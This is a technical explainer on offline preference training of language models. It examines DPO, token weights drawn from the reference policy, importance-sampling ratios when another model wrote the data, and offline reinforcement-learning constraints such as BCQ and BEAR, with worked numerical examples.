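# Risks of letting the reference policy decide which tokens matter in offline preference training

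## Three policies and what a token weight does

Offline preference training adjusts a language model using a fixed collection of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt x, an answer y_w that a human or AI judge chose, and an answer y_l that the judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. The model generates no new answers during training, which keeps the computation low. The best-known methods measure the model's change against a frozen model called the reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before training. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities. Here the actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time.

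Since 2024, several methods have also used the reference policy, or models built from it, to decide how much each token of an answer should count. This is appealing because most tokens in a long answer had little to do with the judge's verdict. But the answers in the data often come from some other model, and the trained model changes during training, so it is less clear what we can learn about a token from the reference's probabilities.

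### From comparisons to a sum over tokens

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into odds. Give each answer a reward r. The probability that the judge prefers y_w to y_l is then

σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the better answer's chance to about 88%. The older method fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref, so a low β lets the trained policy π_θ move further from π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers y that π_θ generates. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π_θ shifts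 probability to answers that π_ref rarely gives.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The best policy under that objective has a known form: π_ref(y|x) times exp(r/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), plus β log Z(x). Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the Z term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), averaged over pairs:

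L_DPO = −log σ( β [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The log-ratio times β serves as the implicit reward of an answer.

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of the answer is a sum. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of token t given its prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens before it. Then

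L_DPO = −log σ( β Σ ℓ_t over the chosen answer − β Σ ℓ_t over the rejected answer ).

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpreted the terms of the sum by deriving the same loss with each token treated as a separate action. At the optimum, βℓ_t equals the token's own reward plus the change in value from the old prefix to the new one, where value is the reward expected from that point on. A token with little reward of its own can therefore receive credit for raising the expected future reward. The comparisons don't determine how credit is divided among tokens, because a judge's verdict is evidence only about the difference between the two sums, and many divisions give the same difference. Token weights are an attempt to choose among those divisions.

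### Three policies, two gaps

The loss contains two policies, π_θ and π_ref. A third, the data-generating policy μ, is the model or people that wrote the answers, and it does not appear in the loss. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, μ and π_ref are the same, because the recipe samples both answers of each pair from the reference and then collects human labels. For public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the answers as the reference if it is available. If it is not, they recommend first fine-tuning a reference on the chosen answers, which brings it closer to the data.

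The arithmetic does not enforce this. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists as an advantage of DPO that its loss does not depend on how the samples were generated, so developers can use other models' answers. They routinely do. UltraFeedback, a dataset common in this literature, contains answers from a mixture of models, graded by GPT-4. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes pairs in which the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. In those pairs, μ is two policies, one for each answer, and neither is the Olmo model being trained. The chosen and rejected answers then also differ in ways unrelated to quality. For instance, larger models write longer answers, and the Olmo team filtered part of its data to limit the difference in length to 100 tokens.

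The gap between the data and the reference is fixed before training starts, since neither changes. The gap between the trained policy and the data starts out the same, because π_θ begins as a copy of π_ref, but it shifts with every update. It opens during training even when the reference wrote all the data. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the shortfall from training on other models' answers to this second gap. A later section discusses coverage, which is how well the data represent what the trained policy would now write.

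How far π_θ moves from the reference policy in practice depends heavily on β. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) found that the better settings let it move a good deal. Earlier recipes had used β = 0.1, but in the paper's runs on UltraFeedback, a Mistral 7B model scored best at 0.01 and a Tulu 2 7B model at 0.02. At 0.005, the Mistral model got worse and the Tulu model degenerated completely. The useful range is therefore close to the point where training breaks down, and a method that relies on the reference has to work in that range.

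### One shared factor, and two places to put a weight

The gradient of the DPO loss shows what each token receives. Training pushes up the log-probability of every chosen token and pushes down that of every rejected token, and it multiplies all of these pushes by the same number:

β × σ( implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w ).

At the first step π_θ equals π_ref, so every log-ratio is zero and the σ term is one half. With β = 0.1, the shared factor is 0.05 for every token, whether it is a comma or the word that settled the comparison. Later the factor shrinks for pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly and grows for those it ranks wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the reference also affects this factor, but the effect applies to whole pairs and is covered in a later section.

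A token weight w_t goes inside the sum:

−log σ( β Σ w_t ℓ_t over the chosen answer − β Σ w_t ℓ_t over the rejected answer ).

A pair weight ω goes outside the logarithm:

−ω × log σ( β Σ ℓ_t over the chosen answer − β Σ ℓ_t over the rejected answer ).

Zhou and colleagues put ω in the outside position and compute it from the probability of both answers under the current policy. This weight changes how much a pair counts in training, but not the proportions among its tokens. It also doesn't change what the reward means. If the model could match the judge's preference rates on every pair, doing so would still be the best fit under any positive ω that treats both answers alike.

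Token weights do move it, because they redefine the score that the loss compares. *GAW-PO* weights only the tokens of rejected answers. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that its weighted loss is no longer an exact rewriting of the KL-penalized objective, and they call it a surrogate. In the gradient of this loss, w_t scales each rejected token's contribution, and the shared factor is now computed from the weighted score.

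They also suggest reading βw_t as a separate β for each token, though this is an interpretation, not a derivation. A token with weight 0.1 has to move ten times as far as a token with weight 1 to change the score by the same amount, so it can also drift ten times as far with the same effect on the loss. A small weight does not keep a token from moving, because all tokens share the model's parameters and updates made for other tokens can move it too.

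### Where the weights come from

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the weighted loss in a general form that allows weights from any source. Plain DPO is the case where every weight is 1. The paper's own weights average 1 over an answer, so they shift emphasis between tokens without increasing the total.

A reference policy can supply token weights in several ways. The simplest is to use its probability for the token, as a theorem-proving system described below does. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) uses the reference's internal activations, or passes its hidden states through a small trainable layer that outputs a mask. GAW-PO computes its weights from gradients on the starting model, comparing the update that would make a rejected token more likely with the updates that training on chosen answers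 would produce. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares two variants of the starting model, one steered towards good answers and the other towards bad ones, and treats a token as valuable if the first variant rates it much more likely than the second does.

Token weights can also come from a source other than the reference policy. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets each weight to 0 or 1 based on how often the token occurs in the answers of the first 4,000 training pairs. Chosen and rejected answers count equally, so swapping their labels would not change the weights. The reference policy is still part of ℓ_t, but it does not affect which tokens are selected.

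Huang and colleagues take their own token weights from attention, the internal weighting by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They show the reference policy both answers, ask which is better, and record how strongly its one-token verdict attends to each token of each answer. They do this with the answers in both orders and average the results. The heaviest tokens are mostly words of judgment such as "Yes", "True" and "No", along with negations such as "doesn".

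Their experiments happen to straddle the gap between data and reference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on answers that it had written itself, while a second model, fine-tuned from the Llama-3-8B base, trained on UltraFeedback's answers from other models. If weights from the reference go bad on foreign text, the second run should look worse. It does on one benchmark and not on the other:

| Starting model and who wrote the answers | Benchmark | DPO | Attention weights |
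|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, own answers | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 49.0% | 60.8% |
| Instruct model, own answers | Arena-Hard | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Base fine-tune, other models' answers | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 22.9% | 21.6% |
| Base fine-tune, other models' answers | Arena-Hard | 38.5% | 49.7% |

The starting models also differ, so this comparison is a poor test of the worry. Still, the eleven-point gain on other models' answers is evidence against the claim that token weights from the reference policy must fail on such answers.

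### Two things called importance

Papers on token weights use the word "importance" in two senses. The first is credit, meaning how much a token contributed to the judge's preference. The second is the importance ratio from statistics, which is used to estimate an average under a policy p from samples produced by a policy q. Multiplying each sample by the ratio p/q corrects the average. If p produces a token with probability 0.3 and q produces it with probability 0.1, each occurrence in q's data counts three times. The ratio doesn't measure credit, since a token with a ratio of 3 can have no effect on the judge's preference and the token that decides the preference can have a ratio of 1.

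A sampling correction therefore needs the probability under μ in its denominator, and a complete one also has to account for how the prefix arose, which the next section explains. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects that WPO uses the current policy's probability as its weight without dividing by the probability under μ. That weight would be a correct adjustment only if μ gave every answer the same probability, which no language model does. The same objection applies to token weights equal to π_ref, which may have other benefits but do not correct for which policy generated the data.

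TIS-DPO mixes the two senses by deriving a credit weight from an importance-sampling argument. TIS stands for token-level importance sampling, and the derivation uses the p/q identity, but the target distribution is an imagined dataset in which every next token has the same expected reward. The resulting weight is an exponential function of the token's estimated reward, so it does not measure how far π_θ has moved from μ.

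### A deciding token and a filler token

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the chosen answer, written by another model, says that they are not. The judge preferred this answer because of the word "not", to which the reference policy assigns a probability of 0.02. The reference policy assigns 0.9 to a "the" a few tokens later.

Plain DPO multiplies both tokens by the same factor, yet it does not push them equally hard. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability has the entry 1 − p for that token's own logit, and negative entries for all the others that add up to −(1 − p). As Dutulescu and colleagues work out, the total size is 2(1 − p). A token that the model already expects has little left to teach. At the first step the trained policy equals the reference, so p can be read straight from π_ref:

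| | Deciding token | Filler token | Deciding ÷ filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1/45 |
| Gradient size, no weight | 1.96 | 0.20 | 9.8 |
| Gradient size × π_ref | 0.039 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Gradient size × (1 − π_ref) | 1.92 | 0.02 | 96 |

These sizes are at the logits. The effect on the model's parameters also depends on the layers below, but the comparison shows which token each rule favors. Without weights, the deciding token gets nearly ten times the push of the filler. A weight equal to π_ref scales the deciding token down 45 times relative to the filler, so the filler ends up with over four times the push. The weighted size is 2p(1 − p), which is the same for p = 0.02 and p = 0.98, so a token the reference hardly ever writes gets exactly as much push as one it almost always writes.

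There is still a respectable case for such a rule. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a system to prove theorems in the formal language Lean, weighting tokens by a power of π_ref with upper and lower limits. They argue that tokens with a very low reference probability are mostly noise or text far from anything the model can use, and that log-ratios on those tokens make training unstable. On 400 optimization problems, with 32 attempts each, the weighted version solved 54.25% and plain DPO 52.00%, a difference of nine problems. With a single attempt, the gap was wider, at 36.25% against 31.00%. The weighted version also divides by the sum of the weights, which removes the effect of answer length, so the gain cannot be attributed to the weights alone. They probably account for some of it, because a setting that let unlikely tokens count for more lowered the single-attempt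 score to 32.75%.

The data there came from the system's own proof searches, so they were close to the reference, and a checker had verified the winning steps. Neither is true in the medicine example. A token with a probability of 0.02 may be an error or something the reference has yet to learn, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

A weight of 1 − π_ref does the opposite, favoring tokens that are unlikely under the reference policy. It raises the deciding token's lead from about 10 to 96, but it also raises the weight of typos, unusual names and formatting that is typical of the other model but not of the reference. When μ is far from π_ref, such tokens may well outnumber the ones that determined the preference.

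Both rules also become outdated during training, because their weights are computed once, from π_ref, before it starts. Suppose training raises the probability of "not" to 0.6, which reduces its unweighted gradient size to 0.8. The π_ref weight is still 0.02, so the weighted gradient size is 0.016. The same rule applied to the current policy would give 0.48, thirty times as much. The 1 − π_ref weight is instead too high, staying at 0.98 when the current policy would give 0.4.

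## Importance weights when another policy produced the data

Unlike a weight computed from π_ref alone, importance sampling, the method behind the importance ratio, accounts for which model generated the answer. We can use its derivation to find the weight each token would need if the goal were to use another model's answers in place of the trained policy's own.

### Correcting an average

Let f(y) be any number attached to an answer, such as its reward. The average of f under the trained policy is the sum of π_θ(y) f(y) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y) changes nothing:

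Σ π_θ(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) × [π_θ(y) / μ(y)] × f(y).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from μ, each weighted by the importance ratio in brackets. The correction fails if π_θ gives answers that μ never gives, because the data contain no examples of those answers to reweight.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one sample. Suppose μ gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, while the trained policy would give each half the time. The ratios are 0.56 for A and 5 for B, so to estimate how often the trained policy gives B, we count each B in the data five times. If a sample of ten answers contains one B, the estimate is 50%, which is correct. But 35% of ten-answer samples contain no B, which makes the estimate 0%, and a sample with two Bs gives an estimate of 100%.

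The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For nine As and one B it is 3.6, so the ten weighted answers are worth fewer than four answers from the trained policy.

### Three ratios for one token

For text, write r_t for the probability of token t under π_θ divided by its probability under μ, both given the same prefix. There are three natural ways to weight token t in an answer of T tokens:

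- the token ratio, r_t;
- the cumulative ratio, r_1 × … × r_t;
- the sequence ratio, r_1 × … × r_T.

The token ratio corrects for how likely the policy in training is to choose a token at a given prefix, but not for how often it reaches that prefix. In the medicine example, suppose μ, the model that wrote the answer, gave "not" a probability of 0.8, while the policy in training gives it 0.02. The ratio for "not" is 0.025. After that word the two models may agree on how the sentence continues, so the later tokens have ratios near 1 and get nearly full weight, even though the policy in training would reach them only a fortieth as often as μ. The cumulative ratio applies the 0.025 to every later token as well. The sequence ratio also applies it to the tokens before "not", which the policy in training reaches as often as μ does.

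The trouble with products is that small disagreements compound. If every token in a 500-token answer has a ratio of 1.02, the three weights are:

| Position of the token | Token ratio | Cumulative ratio | Sequence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | about 20,000 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 7.2 | about 20,000 |
| 250 | 1.02 | 141 | about 20,000 |
| 500 | 1.02 | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |

The ratio averages 1 over answers sampled from μ, so at most one answer in 20,000 can have a weight of 20,000 or more. A dataset of 60,000 answers might contain three of these or none, and the estimate would depend heavily on how many it contained.

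Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, argued for the cumulative ratio in online training, where the model writes new answers as it learns. In this setting, each token's update is proportional to its advantage, which is the expected reward after writing the token minus the expected reward before it. They proved that the cumulative ratio gives the right update on average, because the advantage and gradient of token t depend only on the prompt and the tokens up to t, and the ratios of later tokens average to 1. The sequence ratio also includes those later ratios, which add variance without correcting anything.

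Suppose r_t is independent across positions and has a variance of 0.01 at each, so it typically differs from 1 by about 0.1. By their variance formula, the cumulative ratio at token t then has a variance of 1.01^t − 1, which is 1.7 at token 100, 11 at token 250 and 144 at token 500. In a 500-token answer, the sequence ratio has a variance of 144 at every token, which reduces the effective sample size to one for every 145 answers.

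The paper's own training method does not quite meet a condition of the proof. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, computed from the reward of the finished answer. That reward depends on what μ wrote after token t, and the cumulative ratio does not correct for this.

The experiments used Qwen3 models to solve competition mathematics with the help of Python code. They compared the cumulative ratio with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which uses the token ratio, and with GSPO, which takes the T-th root of the sequence ratio. The root turns a sequence ratio of 20,000 back into 1.02, which reduces the variance but means the correction is no longer exact. On the 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 54.6%, GSPO 55.5% and the cumulative ratio 58.8%.

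Much of that lead came from clipping, which stops a ratio from counting beyond set limits. The logarithm of the cumulative ratio spreads out in proportion to the square root of the token's position, so fixed limits clipped up to 20% of late tokens and hardly any early ones. Zhang and colleagues widened the limits at the same rate. With the exact correction but fixed limits, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 55.7%, barely above GSPO.

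Truncation, which caps the ratio, also reduces variance but reintroduces some of the bias. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, capped the token ratio at 2. In one experiment, the starting model wrote all the answers for the whole run of 40 updates, much as in an offline dataset written by the reference policy. Without any correction, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on number puzzles fell from 8.2% accuracy to 0.2%. With the truncated ratio it reached 20.9%, about half the 46.5% it reached when trained on answers from the current model.

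They also found that the effective sample size of the token ratio is a useful warning sign. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correction worked until the effective sample size fell below half the sample, at the eleventh update. With a cumulative ratio whose variance is 0.01 per position, it would fall below half around token 70.

### What the token ratio leaves behind

Because of the variance, most online systems settle for the token ratio and accept prefixes in μ's proportions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give a bound on what this costs. Let J be the expected reward of the trained policy, and L the approximation to it that training with the token ratio improves. Then

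|J − L| ≤ A_max × T² × κ,

where A_max is the largest possible advantage. To get κ, take the KL divergence from μ to π_θ at each position, at whichever prefix makes it largest, and average over the positions. With T = 500 and κ = 0.0001, the bound is 25 times the largest advantage. If rewards run from 0 to 1, J can't exceed 1, so a bound of 25 guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take a κ of 0.0000004.

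The real error may be far smaller, since κ is based on the worst prefix at every position. The bound's dependence on the square of T is more informative. At the same average divergence, doubling the length of an answer quadruples the bound. Small differences between policies that would be harmless in a one-line answer may matter in a long one.

Hu and colleagues therefore keep or drop whole answers. They measure how far the probabilities of an answer's tokens have moved since it was written, and drop the answer if the average exceeds a threshold. They compared this with dropping individual tokens, using the same measure and threshold. Training that dropped whole answers was stable for 2,160 updates, but training that dropped tokens collapsed by update 1,237, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 51.9% to 26.3%.

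A token's weight, however it is chosen, changes only that token's own term in the update. Even with a weight of zero, the token is still in the prefix of every later token. If the trained policy would never have written it, the later tokens still train the policy on contexts it won't encounter.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, traced a collapse to this. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, raises the probability of those that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The usual practice is to make about four updates before sampling new answers, but they made 1,024. With the usual limits on the token ratio, 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removed more and more of the data and learning stalled. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

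The warning sign was a token whose ratio had dropped below 0.0001 in a below-average answer. Removing the later tokens from the update prevented the collapse, even though their ratios looked ordinary, but removing the low-ratio tokens themselves did not.

A two-token example shows the problem. Suppose μ begins its answer with token c half the time, while π_θ does so once in 20,000 answers. After c, both policies always write token h, so the ratio for h is exactly 1 and shows no mismatch. But π_θ reaches the prefix before h only a ten-thousandth as often as μ does, and that fraction could be arbitrarily small without changing the ratio for h. Therefore, no rule based on one token's ratio at a time can detect the problem at h.

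Their remedy, Mu-GRPO, drops an entire below-average answer if it contains such a token. This removed 0.2% to 4% of the tokens, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 47.3% for ordinary GRPO, 41.8% for GRPO with 1,024 updates per batch, and 48.0% for Mu-GRPO, also with 1,024 updates per batch.

This is also evidence against worrying too much about old data. In one run, Tian and colleagues never refreshed the answers, so the model made 4,096 updates on text from its starting version. This was effectively offline training, and the model still reached 45.7%. A small share of the data caused the damage, and they could find it because they had stored the probability of every token at the time of sampling.

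### Weighting a token by what comes after it

PEAR is the closest of these methods to the offline case, because it trains on a fixed set of answers from another model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*GOOD SFT OPTIMIZES FOR SFT, BETTER SFT PREPARES FOR REINFORCEMENT LEARNING*, 2026) designed it for supervised fine-tuning that prepares a model for later online training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate given answers. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, about 100,000 each for logic puzzles and mathematics, and the dataset includes only those with a correct final result.

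PEAR weights token t by r_(t+1) × … × r_T, the product of the ratios for all later tokens, with a small discount for distance. The cumulative ratio leaves out this part of the sequence ratio. The product of these ratios averages to 1 over all the continuations μ might write, so on an unfiltered sample it would add only noise.

The filter changes this. Among correct answers only, and leaving aside the discount and the clipping, the average weight of a token works out to

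(chance that π_θ succeeds from here) / (chance that μ succeeds from here).

A token therefore gets more weight if the trained model could complete the task from that point. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly, but less formally, that there is little use in teaching the first step of a solution that the model won't follow to the end. The importance ratio serves as a measure of credit here only because a checker first sorted the answers.

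The exact ratio would be too noisy to use, so each token's ratio is clipped to between 0.92 and 1.35, and the final product to between 0.00005 and 148. The "not" with a ratio of 0.025 would be raised to 0.92. The answer with 500 ratios of 1.02 would get a weight of 148 instead of 20,000. The clipped weight is only a rough measure of whether the rest of the answer is likely under the trained model.

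They compared PEAR with plain fine-tuning and with the token ratio, clipped in the same way. These are the average scores on mathematics benchmarks after identical online training:

| Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | Token ratio | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 38% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 30% | 41% |

The token ratio did worse than no weights in three of the four cases. This is surprising because the weight could vary only between 0.92 and 1.35, and some of the difference may be chance variation between runs. PEAR did better at every size. But these scores were measured after the online stage, and before it PEAR did not always beat plain fine-tuning, so the evidence is weaker for a model whose training ends with the offline stage, as it often does with DPO.

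### What carries over to fixed preference pairs

The identity behind importance sampling holds for any sample from μ, however old, as long as we know the probabilities under μ. We know them in one common case, when the reference policy generated the answers. Then μ = π_ref, and the log-ratio ℓ_t in the DPO loss is the logarithm of r_t. DPO therefore already computes the logarithm of the sequence ratio for every answer, but uses it as a reward rather than as a weight.

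ℓ_t no longer has this meaning when the answers come from other models. At the first training step, π_θ equals π_ref, so a ratio with π_ref in the denominator is 1 for every token and corrects nothing. The true ratio for "not" at that step is 0.025, which cannot be computed from the reference's probabilities alone.

μ is hard to recover afterwards, and there is no μ to compute for answers written by people. Preference datasets usually store the text of an answer but not the probability of each token. Hu and colleagues warn that even with the original model, a later computation may not reproduce the sampling probabilities, because the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can disagree. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Li and colleagues point out that the model's ordinary probabilities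 are then not the ones that produced the text.

In PEAR, Zhang and colleagues computed the ratios with Qwen3-32B instead of the true sampler, Qwen3-8B, and first-attempt accuracy on logic puzzles was as good as before. This is somewhat encouraging, but the two models belong to the same family and the tight clipping hides most errors in the ratio, so the result is weak evidence about a dataset that mixes answers from unrelated models.

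Selection is a further obstacle, because a dataset that includes only the best and worst of several answers is not a plain sample from μ, and the ratio π_θ/μ does not undo the selection. Selection helped PEAR because a checker had confirmed every answer, but a judge's preference is a noisier filter. PEAR also has no token-level version for bad answers, although rejected answers make up half of all preference data. When Zhang and colleagues added failed attempts, they gave each one a single weight, because products of ratios are unstable when training pushes probabilities down.

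The unbiasedness proof and the bound from FlashREINFORCE don't carry over directly to DPO, because both concern the expected reward of the trained policy, while DPO fits a classifier to pairs. To treat the pairs as if π_θ had written them, we would multiply each pair's loss by the sequence ratios of both answers. This gives each pair a single weight, as do IS-DPO and WPO, which a later section covers.

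The two-token construction carries over, and a model can run into the problem even if nobody knows μ. DPO pushes down every token of a rejected answer. Once an early token has become very unlikely, the loss keeps pushing down the tokens after it, and since all tokens share the model's parameters, this can affect text that the model does write. Unlike GRPO, DPO weakens this push as the margin between the two answers grows, because the shared factor in its gradient shrinks. How much it weakens depends on β. If one token of a rejected answer that the reference wrote falls to a ten-thousandth of its old probability and nothing else changes, the σ term in the shared factor drops from 0.50 to 0.28 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, the best setting for Mistral 7B in the experiments described above, it drops only to 0.48.

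### Weights that wear off and weights that stay

Even a correct weight is of no use if training would produce the same model without it. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, weighting the loss for one class up to 256 times as heavily as the loss for the other. Early in training, the network predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had any clear effect on its predictions.

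They found the same with BERT, a language model they trained to recognize paraphrases, although it took more than 100 epochs, where three or four are usual. Removing part of one class from the data did have a lasting effect, so the network was still sensitive to the balance between the classes.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Write m for the margin, the amount by which the network favors the right label. When m is large, the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight ω gives

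ω e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log ω)),

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as a margin that is 5.5 smaller. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by making all the margins larger, and there is no limit to this. A fixed handicap of 5.5 matters less and less. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not hold the margins down, and it restored nothing.

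Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for a linear model and data it can separate, the weights affect how fast training approaches its final direction but not the direction itself. The distance to that direction shrinks only like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so the weights can matter for a long time in practice. On data the model can't separate, they matter permanently, because the model has to make some errors and the weights determine which.

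In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) found that the effect of importance weighting on cats and dogs had disappeared by about epoch 230. Vo also used weights to correct for a change in the mix of inputs and saw no benefit. But that test could hardly have shown a benefit, because all the models scored about 50% on a two-class task, no better than guessing.

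The DPO loss has the same shape, with the difference in implicit reward as the margin. A pair weight multiplies the loss, as in these experiments, so its effect should also fade if training continues until the model ranks every pair correctly. Preference training usually stops after a few epochs, which is long before that point judging by the BERT results, so the finding is a reason for caution about pair weights but doesn't show that they are ineffective in practice.

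Token weights are different, because they sit inside the sigmoid and change the margin itself. A toy case makes this clear. Take a chosen answer with two tokens, ignore the rejected answer, and suppose that training can move ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 freely, starting from zero. The loss is

−log σ( β (w_1 ℓ_1 + w_2 ℓ_2) ).

Each step moves ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 in the proportion w_1 to w_2, so their total movements have the same proportion. With weights equal to π_ref, the medicine example has w = 0.02 for "not" and 0.9 for "the", so the log-ratio of "the" moves 45 times as far as that of "not", regardless of the number of steps. A pair weight would multiply both movements by the same number and leave them equal.

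The theory of Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion for many pairs. In the linear case, training approaches the direction of the smallest parameter vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. That condition depends on the token weights, which are part of the definition of the margin, but not on the pair weights. Only a factor common to all tokens in all pairs would leave the direction unchanged, since it acts like a change in β.

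A real language model is not linear, and its tokens share parameters, which probably makes the 45-to-1 split much less sharp. Still, there is no reason to expect the effect of token weights to fade in the way Byrd and Lipton observed. This persistence helps if the weights are right, but if they are wrong and frozen, longer training won't correct the mistake and will move the model further in the direction they set.

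## Overestimation, support constraints and thin data

Importance weights cannot make up for answers missing from the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) pointed out the same limit in their work on simulated robots, *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have since found several ways to keep a policy away from actions missing from the data, or to lower those actions' estimated value. Some of this work carries over to DPO, but the problem takes a different form there.

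### How a missing action gets a high value

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. For text, the state is a prefix and the action is the next token. Each recorded step contains a reward r and a next state s′, and training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

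where γ is a discount just below 1. This use of the model's own estimates as training targets is known as bootstrapping.

The data show what followed action a. But the maximum runs over every action at s′, including those that nobody took there, and for these Q is whatever the network extrapolates. Some of the guesses are too high and some too low, and the maximum picks out the high ones. Suppose every action is really worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 actions, the highest estimate averages 1.5. With 50,000, a plausible size for a language model's vocabulary, it averages 4.2. (A similar upward error can arise when the same data serve for both token weights and updates, as a later section explains.)

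Bootstrapping then passes the error on to earlier states. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) bounds the error after each round of training by the new error from that round plus γ times the largest error at the next state. If each round adds a new error of 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound climbs toward 100. An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't try the overrated action, get a disappointing reward and correct its estimate, as an online agent would.

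In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents on the same data with the same algorithm. One agent collected the data as it learned, and the other only learned from what the first collected. The second agent did much worse in every trial. More data doesn't necessarily help. When Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert recordings of a simulated running robot, its estimated values were large and positive while its real returns were negative, and a larger dataset did not close the gap.

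### Restricting the choice or lowering the estimate

Fujimoto and colleagues address this problem with Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which takes the maximum only over actions that resemble those in the data. In its simplest form, it considers an action a′ in a state only if the dataset contains that action in that state. They proved that in a deterministic environment, if the data consists of complete episodes, the resulting policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. Text generation is deterministic because a prefix and a token determine the next prefix. But long prefixes rarely repeat in a dataset, so at most positions this rule would allow a single token, and the model could only copy the data.

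Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used probabilities instead. They fitted a model of the data-generating policy μ and allowed an action only if

μ(a|s) / (the probability of the likeliest action at s) > τ.

Setting BCQ's threshold τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it near 1 gives imitation. On Atari games, with 10 million recorded steps from one half-trained agent, many existing methods did worse than that agent. BCQ did as well as or better than the agent did when its random exploratory moves were removed. Fujimoto and colleagues described this as similar to robust imitation, which is a modest achievement if the agent was mediocre.

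Kumar and colleagues considered the original BCQ too restrictive. Their method, BEAR, aims for a support constraint: the policy must give zero probability to any action for which μ(a|s) is below ε, and is otherwise free. A distribution constraint keeps the probabilities themselves close to those of μ. Suppose μ picks uniformly among four actions and only one earns a reward. If the KL divergence from μ is capped at 0.1, the best policy picks the rewarded action 46% of the time. A support constraint with ε = 0.1 allows all four actions, so the policy can pick the rewarded one every time.

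Lowering the threshold ε admits better policies but also actions with less reliable values. Kumar and colleagues illustrated this with a grid in which the data-generating policy, μ, usually walks to the wrong corner. Without a constraint, errors from rarely visited squares spread over the whole grid. When the learned policy was held to μ, errors spread less, but it also went to the wrong corner. An intermediate constraint worked best. On simulated robots, BEAR outperformed BCQ when the data came from a mediocre policy. Because μ is unknown, BEAR can't apply the threshold exactly and instead approximates the constraint from samples.

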